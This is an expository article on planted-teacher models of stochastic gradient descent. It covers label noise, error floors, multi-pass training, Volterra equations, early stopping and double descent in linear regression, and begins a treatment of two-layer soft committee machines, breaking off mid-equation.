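# Planted-teacher models of stochastic gradient descent: how a fixed true parameter enters the training equations and what this says about generalisation

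## What a planted teacher is and where it appears in an SGD step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to fit a machine-learning model to data. The model's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a loss function measures how far a prediction is from the recorded answer, called the label. Each step draws one example or a small batch and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

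A planted-teacher model is a mathematical setting for studying this procedure. The theorist fixes a parameter vector $\theta^*$ (the teacher), uses it to label the inputs, usually adds random error to the labels (the label noise), and then runs SGD on a second model with parameters $\theta$ (the student). The training data contain the inputs and the noisy labels but not $\theta^*$. In knowledge distillation, "teacher" instead means a large trained network whose outputs serve as training targets for a smaller one, and there is no known true parameter for either network.

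Suppose a courier charges two euros per unit of distance and one euro per unit of weight. We measure distance, weight and price as deviations from the average parcel, and assume that distance and weight are independent, in units that give each a variance of 1. The teacher is then $\theta^* = (2, 1)$. A clerk records the prices with small errors, which are the label noise $z$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The first parcel is one unit farther and two units heavier than average, so $x = (1, 2)$. Its true price is 4, but the clerk writes 3.5. The student starts at $(0, 0)$, so it predicts 0. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds $0.1 \times 3.5 \times (1, 2)$, which moves the student to $(0.35, 0.7)$.

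On a fresh parcel, the student's price now differs from the true one by $x \cdot (\theta - \theta^*)$. The mean square of this gap over fresh inputs is the generalisation error, which has fallen from 5 before the step to $(0.35 - 2)^2 + (0.7 - 1)^2 \approx 2.81$. It would have fallen to 2.60 if the clerk had written the correct price, so the clerk's mistake added about 0.21. The test error, measured against fresh noisy labels, is larger by $\sigma^2$ for squared loss. Calculating these figures required no held-out parcels.

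This is impossible with real price lists, because nobody has $\theta^*$ or the full distribution of parcels. *Two lectures on stochastic gradient descent* (Loureiro, 2024) describes the problem as a gap between the population risk, an average over all possible data, and the empirical risk, an average over the samples in hand. A practitioner can estimate the population risk from held-out examples, but cannot tell from the estimate how much is due to bad labels and how much to too little training. A low empirical risk does not guarantee a low population risk either, since neural networks have parameter settings that fit the training data as well as possible and still generalise very badly. The teacher setting removes the gap but requires strong assumptions about where the data come from. Loureiro presents this as a deliberate trade, since classical analyses of SGD assume little about the data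 but a lot about the loss, such as convexity, which neural networks violate.

### Origin, and the word "planted"

The framework comes from the statistical physics of neural networks. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, trace it to "model B" in a 1989 paper by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida on the storage capacity of networks. Storage capacity here is the number of random patterns with random labels that a perceptron, a unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, can classify. In model B, a second perceptron with fixed weights produces the labels instead, and the task is to recover those weights. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, developed this into a theory of how generalisation error depends on the number of examples. They found that the number of examples must generally grow in proportion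 to the number of adjustable weights before the error falls appreciably. They described training by an equilibrium distribution over networks, so their curves show how error changes with the amount of data but not with training time.

In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), Krogh and Hertz had already solved for the generalisation error at every moment of training, for a linear student trained on all its examples at once. This error is proportional to the squared distance between the teacher's weights and the student's. With exact labels, it decays to zero exponentially if there are more examples than the student has inputs, and more slowly, as $t^{-1/2}$, if the two numbers are equal.

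"Planted" is a term from statistical inference, which Zdeborová and Krzakala explain with linear equations. A random system $y = Fx$ with more equations than unknowns has no solution. If someone first picks $x^*$ and computes $y = Fx^*$, the system looks similar but has a hidden solution, and the entries of $y$, which were independent before, all depend on $x^*$. Mark Jerrum introduced planting in mathematics in the same spirit, hiding a large clique (a set of mutually connected nodes) in a random graph to study how hard it is to find. The student in the inference literature is often an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows the distributions that produced $x^*$ and the noise, whereas an SGD student has only an update rule.

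### The teacher inside the update

From here on, inputs $x$ have $d$ independent entries with mean zero and variance $1/d$, so the length of $x$ is close to 1. Let $\ell$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. One SGD step on a single example is

$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \eta\, x\, \ell(x\cdot\theta^k,\; x\cdot\theta^*,\; z),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a batch of $B$ examples, the batch average of $x\,\ell$ takes the place of the single product. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, use this form with an optional regularisation term. In their version $\theta$ may also have several columns, one per hidden unit, which brings two-layer networks under the same formula.

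For squared loss with a factor of one half, the derivative is $\ell = x\cdot\theta - x\cdot\theta^* - z$, which is the student's error on that example. In logistic regression with labels $y = \mathrm{sign}(x\cdot\theta^* + z)$, the derivative is $-y/(1 + e^{\,y\, x\cdot\theta})$, so the teacher and the noise affect it only through the sign $y$, and label noise matters only on examples where it is large enough to flip that sign. Whatever the loss, $\theta^*$ is a constant in the equation. Nishiyama and Imaizumi therefore stack $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ into one long parameter whose second half never changes. Their general theorem about stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time approximation to SGD, then covers the planted case too.

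For a fixed $\theta^k$, the average of all possible next steps is the drift, $-\eta$ times the mean of $x\,\ell$. The scatter around that average is the noise term, whose covariance is roughly $\eta^2/B$ times the covariance of $x\,\ell$. Both depend on the teacher, because $\ell$ contains $x\cdot\theta^*$. The teacher gives the drift a direction. In the courier example, the average step on a fresh parcel points straight from the student to the teacher. The teacher also affects the size of the noise, because $\ell$ is typically large while the student is far from the teacher, and the random choice of examples then moves the parameters more. It can affect the shape of the noise as well. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, find a teacher-dependent part even in the covariance of updates at right angles to the teacher. SGD noise is therefore neither constant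 in strength nor independent of the teacher.

The noise term has two sources, sampling and label errors, and squared loss separates them. In the courier example, the student is exactly at the teacher when $\theta = (2, 1)$. If the clerk copies prices correctly, every parcel then gives $\ell = 0$, so the student stays put whichever parcel comes next. Sampling noise, the scatter that comes from which examples SGD draws rather than from errors in their labels, is therefore zero at this point. But if the clerk writes 3.5 for the parcel worth 4, the same learning rate of 0.1 moves the student off the correct answer to $(1.95, 0.9)$. Label noise keeps doing this however long training lasts, unless the learning rate shrinks.

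Sampling noise vanishes at the teacher only because the student can match it exactly. Seung and colleagues also studied unrealisable rules, which no setting of the student's weights can reproduce. The student then makes errors on some examples even at its best setting, so sampling noise persists even when the labels have no noise.

### One pass or many

One-pass SGD (also called online SGD) uses each example only once. The student's current parameters are therefore independent of the next example, so the average step follows the gradient of the population risk exactly. Loureiro describes one-pass SGD as noisy gradient descent on the population risk, even though nobody training on real data can evaluate that function. With a batch size of one, the number of steps equals the number of samples, so a curve of error against training time is also a curve of error against data. Loureiro considers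 the assumption of endless fresh data a good approximation for large language models, whose training sets run to billions of tokens.

Multi-pass SGD draws repeatedly from a fixed set of $n$ examples, and this changes what label noise does. The drift is now $-\eta$ times the average of $x_i\,\ell_i$ over those $n$ examples, and their label errors $z_i$ are frozen. In one-pass training with squared loss the errors average out of the drift and survive only in the noise term. In multi-pass training they stay in the drift, which leads towards the minimum of the training loss, and the frozen errors have displaced that minimum from $\theta^*$. This is overfitting, and one-pass theory cannot describe it. (With more parameters than examples, a linear student can go all the way and fit every noisy label. At that point every $\ell_i$ is zero and the noise term vanishes entirely, label noise included,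 but only because the clerk's mistakes are now part of $\theta$.)

Multi-pass SGD approaches one-pass SGD when $n/d$ grows without bound and the batch size stays constant, because it rarely draws an example it has used before. Nishiyama and Imaizumi recover equations for one-pass SGD from their multi-pass theory in this limit.

### From a random run to a deterministic equation

Each SGD run is random, but the theory produces a single error curve because the random effects mostly cancel when $d$ is large. With inputs scaled as above, the generalisation error of a linear student is the average of $(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$ over coordinates. One step changes this average by an amount of order $1/d$, partly predictable and partly random, so a visible change takes a number of steps proportional to $d$. Over that many steps, the predictable parts add up to order 1, while the random parts add up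 to only order $\sqrt{d} \times 1/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which is a thousandth when $d$ is a million.

In the high-dimensional limit $d \to \infty$, the random remainder disappears and the average follows a deterministic equation in the rescaled time $t = \eta k/d$. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. For a two-layer student, the generalisation error depends on a few such averages, the overlaps between weight vectors. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that under one-pass SGD the overlaps stay within a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the deterministic solution. A single run with 784 inputs already lay very close to their predicted curve. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) uses the same reduction. The constant in the theorem depends on how long training lasts, and the related bound that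 Loureiro presents grows exponentially with time, so the guarantee covers only a fixed stretch of rescaled time. Loureiro notes that this is only a bound and that for some problems the agreement lasts much longer, but treats the general question as open.

In the deterministic limit, the variation from run to run disappears, but noise still affects the dynamics. A random perturbation with no preferred direction increases the squared distance to the teacher on average, by the square of its own length. At a fixed learning rate these increases accumulate, and they appear in the limiting equation as a term in $\eta^2$. Removing the noise altogether also requires shrinking the learning rate as $d$ grows, as *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) does. Individual coordinates can also stay random while their averages become deterministic. In multi-pass training,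 this requires a more complex method, dynamical mean-field theory, which follows one typical coordinate as a random process.

### Stochastic gradient flow

Discrete steps are awkward to analyse, and much of the literature replaces them with a continuous-time equation whose drift and covariance match those of SGD. This is stochastic gradient flow (some authors call it the stochastic modified equation). For batches much smaller than the data set, and without regularisation, Nishiyama and Imaizumi write it as

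$$d\theta = -\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,\ell_i\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\delta}}\,\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,\ell_i\,dW_i, \qquad \delta = \frac{n}{d},\quad \tau = \frac{\eta}{B}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss derivative on example $i$, which depends on the teacher, and the $W_i$ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous version of a random walk. The constant $\tau$ is the temperature, which arises because one SGD step covers a time $\eta/d$. The drift per step is proportional to $\eta$, so the drift per unit of time does not depend on the learning rate. The covariance per step is proportional to $\eta^2/B$, so the covariance per unit of time is proportional to $\eta/B$. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size therefore leaves the equation unchanged. Setting $\tau = 0$ removes the noise from the choice of batches and gives ordinary gradient flow.

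The match covers only two moments. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, show that SGD and stochastic gradient flow do not agree in general in high dimensions, and Nishiyama and Imaizumi do not prove that they do. During one epoch (as many draws as there are examples), the number of times random sampling picks a given example varies, and the probability that it misses the example is about 37 per cent. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, and their jumps remain in the high-dimensional limit, whereas Brownian motion has no jumps. The discrepancy fades as the learning rate becomes small. It is also absent from the error curves of least-squares linear regression, even at large learning rates, because the equations for the error there involve only the mean and covariance of the noise.

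## Linear regression with a true weight vector and noisy labels

In linear regression, the label of an input $x$ is $y = x\cdot\theta^* + z$, as in the courier's price list but with any number of weights. With squared loss, the model can be solved completely for both one-pass and multi-pass SGD. The solution splits the final error into a part due to the label noise $z$ and a part due to the random choice of examples.

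### Drift and noise in one-pass SGD

Take Gaussian inputs, a batch size of one and a new example at every step. Write $e = \theta - \theta^*$ for the student's error vector and $E = |e|^2/d$ for its mean squared entry, which is the generalisation error. One step changes the error vector by

$$\Delta = -\eta\, x\,(x\cdot e - z).$$

The inputs have covariance $I/d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the label noise is independent of them with mean zero. The drift is therefore

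$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = -\frac{\eta}{d}\, e.$$

The covariance needs one fact about Gaussian vectors, namely that $(x\cdot e)^2\, xx^\top$ has mean $(|e|^2 I + 2ee^\top)/d^2$. Subtracting the product of the means removes one of the two copies of $ee^\top/d^2$, and the label noise adds $\sigma^2 I/d$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta) = \frac{\eta^2}{d}\left[(E + \sigma^2)\, I + \frac{ee^\top}{d}\right].$$

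The $\sigma^2$ term comes from label noise, and the other terms come from sampling noise. Most of the noise is the same in every direction. The last term doubles the sampling noise along the line between student and teacher, but this is only one of $d$ directions, so the term's effect on the error disappears as $d$ grows.

### The error floor

After a step, the generalisation error is $|e + \Delta|^2/d$. Its expected change has a part from the drift, $2e\cdot\mathbb{E}[\Delta]/d = -2\eta E/d$, and a part from the squared length of the step. The squared length is $\eta^2 |x|^2 (x\cdot e - z)^2$, and since $|x|^2$ is close to 1, its mean is close to $\eta^2(E + \sigma^2)$. Now count time in units of $d$ steps, $t = k/d$. (The rescaled time of the previous section was $\eta k/d$. Leaving $\eta$ out makes its effect easier to see.) In the high-dimensional limit,

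$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -(2\eta - \eta^2)\,E + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

With a zero start, $E$ begins at $\rho^2$, the teacher's mean squared entry, and the solution is

$$E(t) = E_\infty + (\rho^2 - E_\infty)\,e^{-\eta(2-\eta)t}, \qquad E_\infty = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2-\eta}.$$

The error converges only if $\eta$ is below 2. Each step multiplies the student's error on the current example by $1 - \eta|x|^2$, or about $1-\eta$. At $\eta = 1$ the student fits the new label exactly. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, and at 2 the error keeps its size but changes sign, so the step makes no progress even when the labels are noiseless.

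The constant $E_\infty$ is the floor, the error that remains however many fresh examples the student trains on. It is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so with exact labels the error tends to zero at any learning rate below 2. At the floor, the student's own error makes up a fraction $\eta/2$ of its mean squared error on noisy labels, and label noise makes up the rest.

As a running example, let $\rho^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The floor is $0.5 \times 0.25/1.5 \approx 0.083$, so the test error is 0.33. The table compares other learning rates for the same teacher and labels. Its last row uses a decaying schedule.

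| Learning rate | Floor | $E$ after $2d$ examples | $E$ after $10d$ examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| best decaying schedule | 0 | 0.27 | 0.036 |

Learning is fastest at $\eta = 1$, where the exponent $\eta(2-\eta)$ peaks, but the floor there is three times as high as at $\eta = 0.5$. Raising $\eta$ above 1 slows learning and raises the floor further. At $\eta = 1.5$, learning is only as fast as at $\eta = 0.5$, and the floor is nine times as high.

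Collins–Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, proved that a single run follows a deterministic curve of this kind. For a fixed number of steps per dimension, the deviation shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. They did not need Gaussian inputs or a vanishing learning rate, and they allowed inputs with unequal variances, which matter for power-law teachers. (They put a factor one half in the error, as does most of the related work below. The formulas here leave it out.)

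### What a decaying learning rate does

If $\eta$ shrinks during training, the floor shrinks with it. The best rate at each moment is the one that makes $dE/dt$ most negative, which is

$$\eta = \frac{E}{E + \sigma^2}.$$

In the running example, the optimal rate starts at 0.8, when most of the difference between the student's prediction and a new label comes from the student's inaccurate weights, and falls as label noise accounts for more of that difference. Late in training the optimal rate is close to $1/t$, and the error falls as $\sigma^2/t$, or $\sigma^2 d/k$ after $k$ examples, so it no longer levels off at a floor.

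Nobody training on real data knows $E$, but a simple schedule such as $\eta = 1/(1+t)$ gives the same late behaviour. The important properties are that $\eta$ goes to zero and its integral over time diverges. The textbook schedule $\eta = 1/k$, with $k$ the raw step count, also has these properties, but it is useless when $d$ is large because the drift per step is $-(\eta/d)e$. After $k$ steps, the total pull towards the teacher is only about $(\log k)/d$. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) makes this point for multi-pass SGD and suggests $n/(n+k)$ instead.

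### Reusing a fixed set of samples

Multi-pass SGD draws from only $n = \delta d$ examples, so the label errors in the training loss stay fixed and the data no longer cover all directions equally.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, and let $\hat H = X^\top X/\delta$, which is $d$ times their empirical covariance. With unlimited data $\hat H$ would be the identity. With finite data its eigenvalues spread out, because chance gives the sample more variation in some directions than in others. In the high-dimensional limit they follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution $\mu$, which has mean 1 and density

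$$\mu(x) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - x)(x - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi x}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\right)^2,$$

together with a lump of weight $1-\delta$ at zero if $\delta$ is below 1. At $\delta = 2$ the eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91, so the student learns some directions more than thirty times as fast as others.

For $\delta$ above 1, the drift now leads to the least-squares solution $\hat\theta$, which minimises the training loss. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, write this solution as the teacher plus a displacement. The displacement is the inverse of the empirical covariance applied to the average product of input and label error. In a direction where the empirical covariance has eigenvalue $x$, the displacement has variance $\sigma^2/(\delta x)$, so it is largest in the directions where the inputs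 vary least.

The noise term is harder. Its exact covariance is a sum over all $n$ examples, each weighted by the student's squared error on that example. Homogenised SGD, the equation that Paquette and colleagues study, replaces those separate weights by their average, the mean squared training error $L$. In the notation used here, with time $s = \eta k/d$ and temperature $\tau = \eta/B$, it is

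$$d\theta = -\hat H(\theta - \hat\theta)\,ds + \sqrt{\tau L\,\hat H}\;dW,$$

where $W$ is a $d$-dimensional Brownian motion. The $n$ examples now affect the noise only through $\hat H$ and one number, $L$.

This is a crude simplification of the noise covariance matrix. Gross and colleagues found that when there are only slightly more samples than weights, the spectrum of the true noise covariance deviates markedly from that of the curvature matrix $\hat H$. But the error is a quadratic function of the weights and depends on the noise only through averages over very many directions. For such functions, *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* proves that SGD and homogenised SGD agree in the limit, at learning rates that do not shrink, whenever $n$ lies between two fixed powers of $d$. The individual weights of the two processes need not be close, and according to the paper they probably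 are not.

### The Volterra equations

In homogenised SGD, each eigenvector of $\hat H$ can be followed separately. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $x$, the part of the teacher that the student has not yet learned decays as $e^{-xs}$, while the student acquires a fraction $1 - e^{-xs}$ of the displacement caused by label errors. Sampling noise adds variance at the rate $\tau x L$, and the drift removes it at the rate $2x$. The directions are coupled only through $L$, which depends on all of them.

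Averaging over the eigenvalues gives two equations, one for the training error $L$ and one for the test error $R$. Nishiyama and Imaizumi state them as follows for a zero start:

$$L(s) = L_0(s) + \tau\int_0^s H_2(s-u)\,L(u)\,du,$$

$$R(s) = R_0(s) + \tau\int_0^s H_1(s-u)\,L(u)\,du,$$

where $H_i(s) = \int x^i e^{-2xs}\,d\mu(x)$. The functions $L_0$ and $R_0$ are the errors without sampling noise, that is, under gradient flow:

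$$L_0(s) = \rho^2 H_1(s) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}H_0(s) + \frac{\delta-1}{\delta}\,\sigma^2,$$

$$R_0(s) = \rho^2 H_0(s) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\int\frac{(1-e^{-xs})^2}{x}\,d\mu(x) + \sigma^2.$$

Their time unit includes the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.5$, one unit of $s$ is $2d$ steps.

In $R_0$, the $\rho^2$ term is the part of the teacher still to be learned. It starts at $\rho^2$ and decays. The integral multiplied by $\sigma^2/\delta$ is fitted label noise, which starts at zero and grows. The last $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the fresh test labels, which no student can predict. Fitting label noise raises the test error but lowers the training error $L_0$. With $d$ weights and $n$ labels, the student can fit a fraction $1/\delta$ of the label noise, so that part of the training error decays and the remaining fraction $(\delta-1)/\delta$ stays.

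Equations of this type, in which the unknown function also appears inside an integral over its own past, are called Volterra equations. The integral adds up the remaining effects of earlier sampling noise. At time $u$, this noise perturbs the weights with a strength set by the training error $L(u)$, and the factor $H_1(s-u)$ gives how much of that perturbation remains in the test error at time $s$. Perturbations fade quickly in directions the data cover well and slowly in directions they cover thinly, so $H_1$ does not decay as a single exponential. The first equation involves only $L$, so it can be solved first, and a single integration then gives $R$.

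With unlimited data, all eigenvalues equal 1, the memory factors become $e^{-2(s-u)}$, and training and test error are equal. Differentiating the equation then gives $dE/ds = -(2-\tau)E + \tau\sigma^2$, which is the earlier one-pass equation in the new time unit. Setting $dE/ds = 0$ gives the error floor, $\tau\sigma^2/(2-\tau)$, which now also applies to batches.

Paquette and co-authors derived these equations from homogenised SGD and random matrix theory. Nishiyama and Imaizumi derived them as a special case of their dynamical mean-field theory, which also covers nonlinear models. Fan and Wang also reach a closed linear integral equation in the linear case. Nishiyama and Imaizumi's derivation applies to stochastic gradient flow, so the guarantee for SGD itself, which takes finite steps, comes from the work on homogenised SGD.

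### Where training ends

After a long time with more samples than weights, the $\rho^2$ terms vanish and $L$ settles to a constant, which can be taken out of the integrals. The total weight of the memory factor $H_2$ is $\int x^2/(2x)\,d\mu = 1/2$, because the mean eigenvalue is 1. That of $H_1$ is also $1/2$. The average of $1/x$ is $\delta/(\delta-1)$. So

$$L_\infty = \frac{(1-1/\delta)\,\sigma^2}{1-\tau/2}, \qquad R_\infty = \frac{\delta}{\delta-1}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau}{2}\,L_\infty.$$

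The stability limit is $\tau < 2$, as before. Above it, each kick on average causes later kicks at least as large as itself.

In the running example with $\delta = 2$, the final test error without sampling noise is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.50$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the training error settles at $0.125/0.75 \approx 0.167$, and sampling noise adds a quarter of that, or 0.042, bringing the test error to about 0.54. With unlimited data at the same temperature, the test error was 0.33. Label noise that the student has fitted adds 0.25 to the final error, six times as much as sampling noise.

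Sampling noise itself adds less error here than in one-pass training. Its contribution is the one-pass floor multiplied by $1 - 1/\delta$, because a student that has fitted part of the label noise makes smaller errors on its training examples, and the random fluctuations in its updates are proportional to those errors.

A decaying learning rate therefore helps much less than it does with fresh data. Paquette and colleagues prove that if the rate goes to zero while its integral diverges, the test error of SGD converges to that of gradient flow. In the example, this lowers the test error only from 0.54 to 0.50, because smaller steps cannot remove label errors that have become part of the training loss. With unlimited data, the same change lowers the test error from 0.33 to 0.25, the best any student can do.

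### When to stop early

Since the unlearned part of the teacher shrinks while fitted label noise grows, the test error can fall and then rise again. Stopping at the lowest point is early stopping. The formula for $R_0$ shows exactly when it helps. In a direction with eigenvalue $x$, the error is lowest at

$$s_x = \frac{1}{x}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta x\rho^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is infinite if $\sigma^2 = 0$, so stopping gradient flow early never helps when the labels are exact. With any label noise, $s_x$ is finite in every direction, and stopping at the right time gives a lower test error than training to the end. In the running example at $\delta = 2$, the best stopping time is about 1.1 for the best-covered directions and 6.1 for the worst-covered ones. Numerically, the best single stopping time for all directions together is near $s = 4$, where the test error is about 0.43, compared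 with 0.50 at the end of training. At $\tau = 0.5$, the minimum is about 0.48, near $s = 5$, compared with 0.54 at the end.

These gains are modest, but they become large when the number of samples is close to the number of weights, because some eigenvalues are then almost zero and the label noise fitted in those directions is very large. At $\delta = 1.1$, the final test error under gradient flow is 2.75, compared with 1.25 for the untrained student, which predicts zero for every input. Stopping training at the right time gives an error below 0.7.

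One-pass SGD at a fixed learning rate has no such minimum. Its error moves steadily towards the floor, so a student that starts above the floor gains nothing by stopping early. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, give this as a reason not to rely on one-pass theory alone when studying generalisation.

With $2d$ examples and $\eta = 0.5$ again, reusing examples gives a lower test error than a single pass, provided training stops in time. A single pass without repeats ends at a test error of 0.54. The same number of steps with random draws ends at about 0.66, because SGD has by then missed some examples and repeated others. With further training, the error falls to a minimum of 0.48 after roughly five times as many steps as there are examples. Even the best decaying schedule for a single pass only reaches 0.52. If the student is trained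 to the end, however, its error rises back to 0.54, the same as after one pass. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette saw a related pattern in simulations with $d = 2000$. Multi-pass SGD was far better than one-pass SGD on small data sets and slightly worse on larger ones.

The difference between training on a fixed data set and training on endless fresh data, after the same number of steps, is called the bootstrap risk. The Volterra equations give it exactly at every time. In the example, it starts at zero and ends at 0.21.

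### When the student can fit every label

With fewer samples than weights ($\delta$ below 1), the student can fit every noisy label, and $L_0$ tends to zero. This happens because a fraction $1-\delta$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, so $H_0$ tends to $1-\delta$ and the two $\sigma^2$ terms cancel. Since $L$ controls the strength of the kicks, the sampling noise also tends to zero. Gross and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the covariance matrix.

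Noise from earlier in training could in principle have left the student permanently off course. *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk* (Veiga, Remizova and Macris, 2024) gives a relevant one-dimensional example, in which a particle is pulled towards a point at rate $a$ while noise of strength $b$ disturbs it. If $a$ and $b$ are constant and the learning rate is $\gamma$, the particle's position keeps a variance of $\gamma b^2/2a$ indefinitely. If the pull persists but the noise fades fast enough that the total of $b^2$ over time is finite, the variance goes to zero and the particle converges to the point.

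Linear regression with $\delta$ above 1 corresponds to the constant noise, and with $\delta$ below 1 to the fading one. There are also $d - n$ directions without any pull, in which the training data do not vary at all, but SGD updates are combinations of training inputs, so the noise cannot push the student there either. The final test error is therefore that of gradient flow, at any temperature below 2:

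$$R_\infty = (1-\delta)\,\rho^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ in the running example, the test error is 1.0. Half of it comes from the part of the teacher that lies in directions the training data do not span. The other half comes from label noise, 0.25 in the fresh test labels and 0.25 that the student has fitted. A decaying learning rate would not change this error, because a constant rate leaves no noise floor here. Early stopping still helps, most of all when $\delta$ is just under 1, where the second term diverges. Together with the formula for $\delta$ above 1, this one produces the peak known as double descent, in which test error rises as the number of samples approaches the number of weights and falls again beyond it.

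### Sampling noise never improves the result

In linear regression, the noise in SGD does not improve generalisation on average, contrary to the common explanation that it acts as a regulariser and steers the student to solutions that generalise better. The drift is linear in $\theta$, so the average of the weights over many runs of homogenised SGD follows gradient flow exactly. The test error is a convex function of the weights, so its average over runs is at least its value at the average weights. Noise can therefore only raise the expected test error at any given time. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues prove this for any bounded noise with mean zero, and the argument still holds if the distribution of test inputs changes, as long as the error stays convex. The result also follows directly from the Volterra equation for $R$, because the memory integral is never negative.

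The proof relies on linearity and convexity, so it does not carry over to neural networks, but it does suggest some caution about experiments that seem to show a benefit from noise. SGD can be much faster than full-batch methods for the same amount of computation, so its test error may be lower only because training has progressed further. By the same paper's estimate, SGD is generally faster on image data sets, while full-batch gradient descent with momentum is faster on the uncorrelated Gaussian inputs used in this section.

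## A small two-layer network learning from another

In linear regression with fresh data, the average SGD step points from the student to the teacher wherever the student starts. This may not be true in a network with a hidden layer, because the output is a nonlinear function of the weights, and several units may learn the same part of the task while another part goes unlearned. The simplest planted-teacher model with these features uses one two-layer network as the teacher and another as the student.

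### The soft committee machine

A hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function $g$, the activation function. The network then adds up the units' values, each multiplied by an output weight. A teacher with $M$ hidden units labels an input as

$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v^*_m\, g(w^*_m\cdot x) + z,$$

where $w^*_m$ is the weight vector of unit $m$, $v^*_m$ is its output weight and $z$ is label noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A courier would be such a teacher if the price consisted of $M$ surcharges, each of which rose with some combination of distance and weight and then levelled off. The student has the same form, with $K$ hidden units, weight vectors $w_i$ and output weights $v_i$. If all output weights are fixed at 1, so that only the first layer learns, physicists call the network a soft committee machine.

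Most exact results concern the sigmoidal activation $g(u) = \mathrm{erf}(u/\sqrt2)$, which rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$. The usual comparisons are linear units, with $g(u) = u$, and rectified linear units (ReLU), which output $u$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The equations for this model date from 1995. Biehl and Schwarze studied the case of one teacher unit and two student units. Saad and Solla solved the model for any number of units in either network in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, and used the solution to study the learning rate in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. These derivations were heuristic. Goldt and colleagues proved the equations in 2019 and applied them to students with more units than the teacher. If the student has $K$ units and the teacher has $M$, then $L = K - M$ is a precise measure of how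 many units the student has beyond those the target function needs. The more common measure, which compares the number of parameters with the number of examples, is not very informative for nonlinear functions.

### Three tables of overlaps

An input affects the two networks only through the sums $\lambda_i = w_i\cdot x$ in the student and $\nu_m = w^*_m\cdot x$ in the teacher. In one-pass SGD the student's weights are independent of the next input, so for Gaussian inputs these $K + M$ sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are the overlaps:

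$$R_{in} = \frac{w_i\cdot w^*_n}{d}, \qquad Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{d}, \qquad T_{nm} = \frac{w^*_n\cdot w^*_m}{d}.$$

$R$ compares student units with teacher units, $Q$ compares student units with one another, and $T$ does the same for the teacher and never changes. (These overlaps are not divided by the lengths of the vectors, so $Q_{ii}$ also records how long $w_i$ is.) A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no other parameters. The overlaps and the output weights therefore determine every average over inputs, including the generalisation error $E$. For sigmoidal units,

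$$E = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i,k} v_i v_k\, A(Q_{ik}) + \sum_{n,m} v^*_n v^*_m\, A(T_{nm}) - 2\sum_{i,n} v_i v^*_n\, A(R_{in})\Big],$$

where $A$ is the arcsine of the overlap after division by $\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)}$, and $a$ and $b$ are the self-overlaps of the two units concerned. Goldt and colleagues include a factor of one half in the error, so their version has $1/\pi$ in front.

With 784 inputs and four hidden units in each network, the student has 3,136 first-layer weights, but its error depends on only 26 changing overlaps, 16 in $R$ and 10 in $Q$.

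### The equations, term by term

Let $e$ be the student's output minus the teacher's output before label noise. One SGD step on a fresh example changes the weights of student unit $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, v_i\, g'(\lambda_i)\,(e - z)\,x.$$

The product of this change with $w^*_n/d$ is the change in $R_{in}$. For $Q_{ik}$, both vectors move, so the change includes the product of the two steps, which is of order $\eta^2$. Averaging over the example and its label noise, with time $t = k/d$ after $k$ steps, gives

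$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt} = -\eta\, v_i\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,\nu_n\, e\rangle,$$

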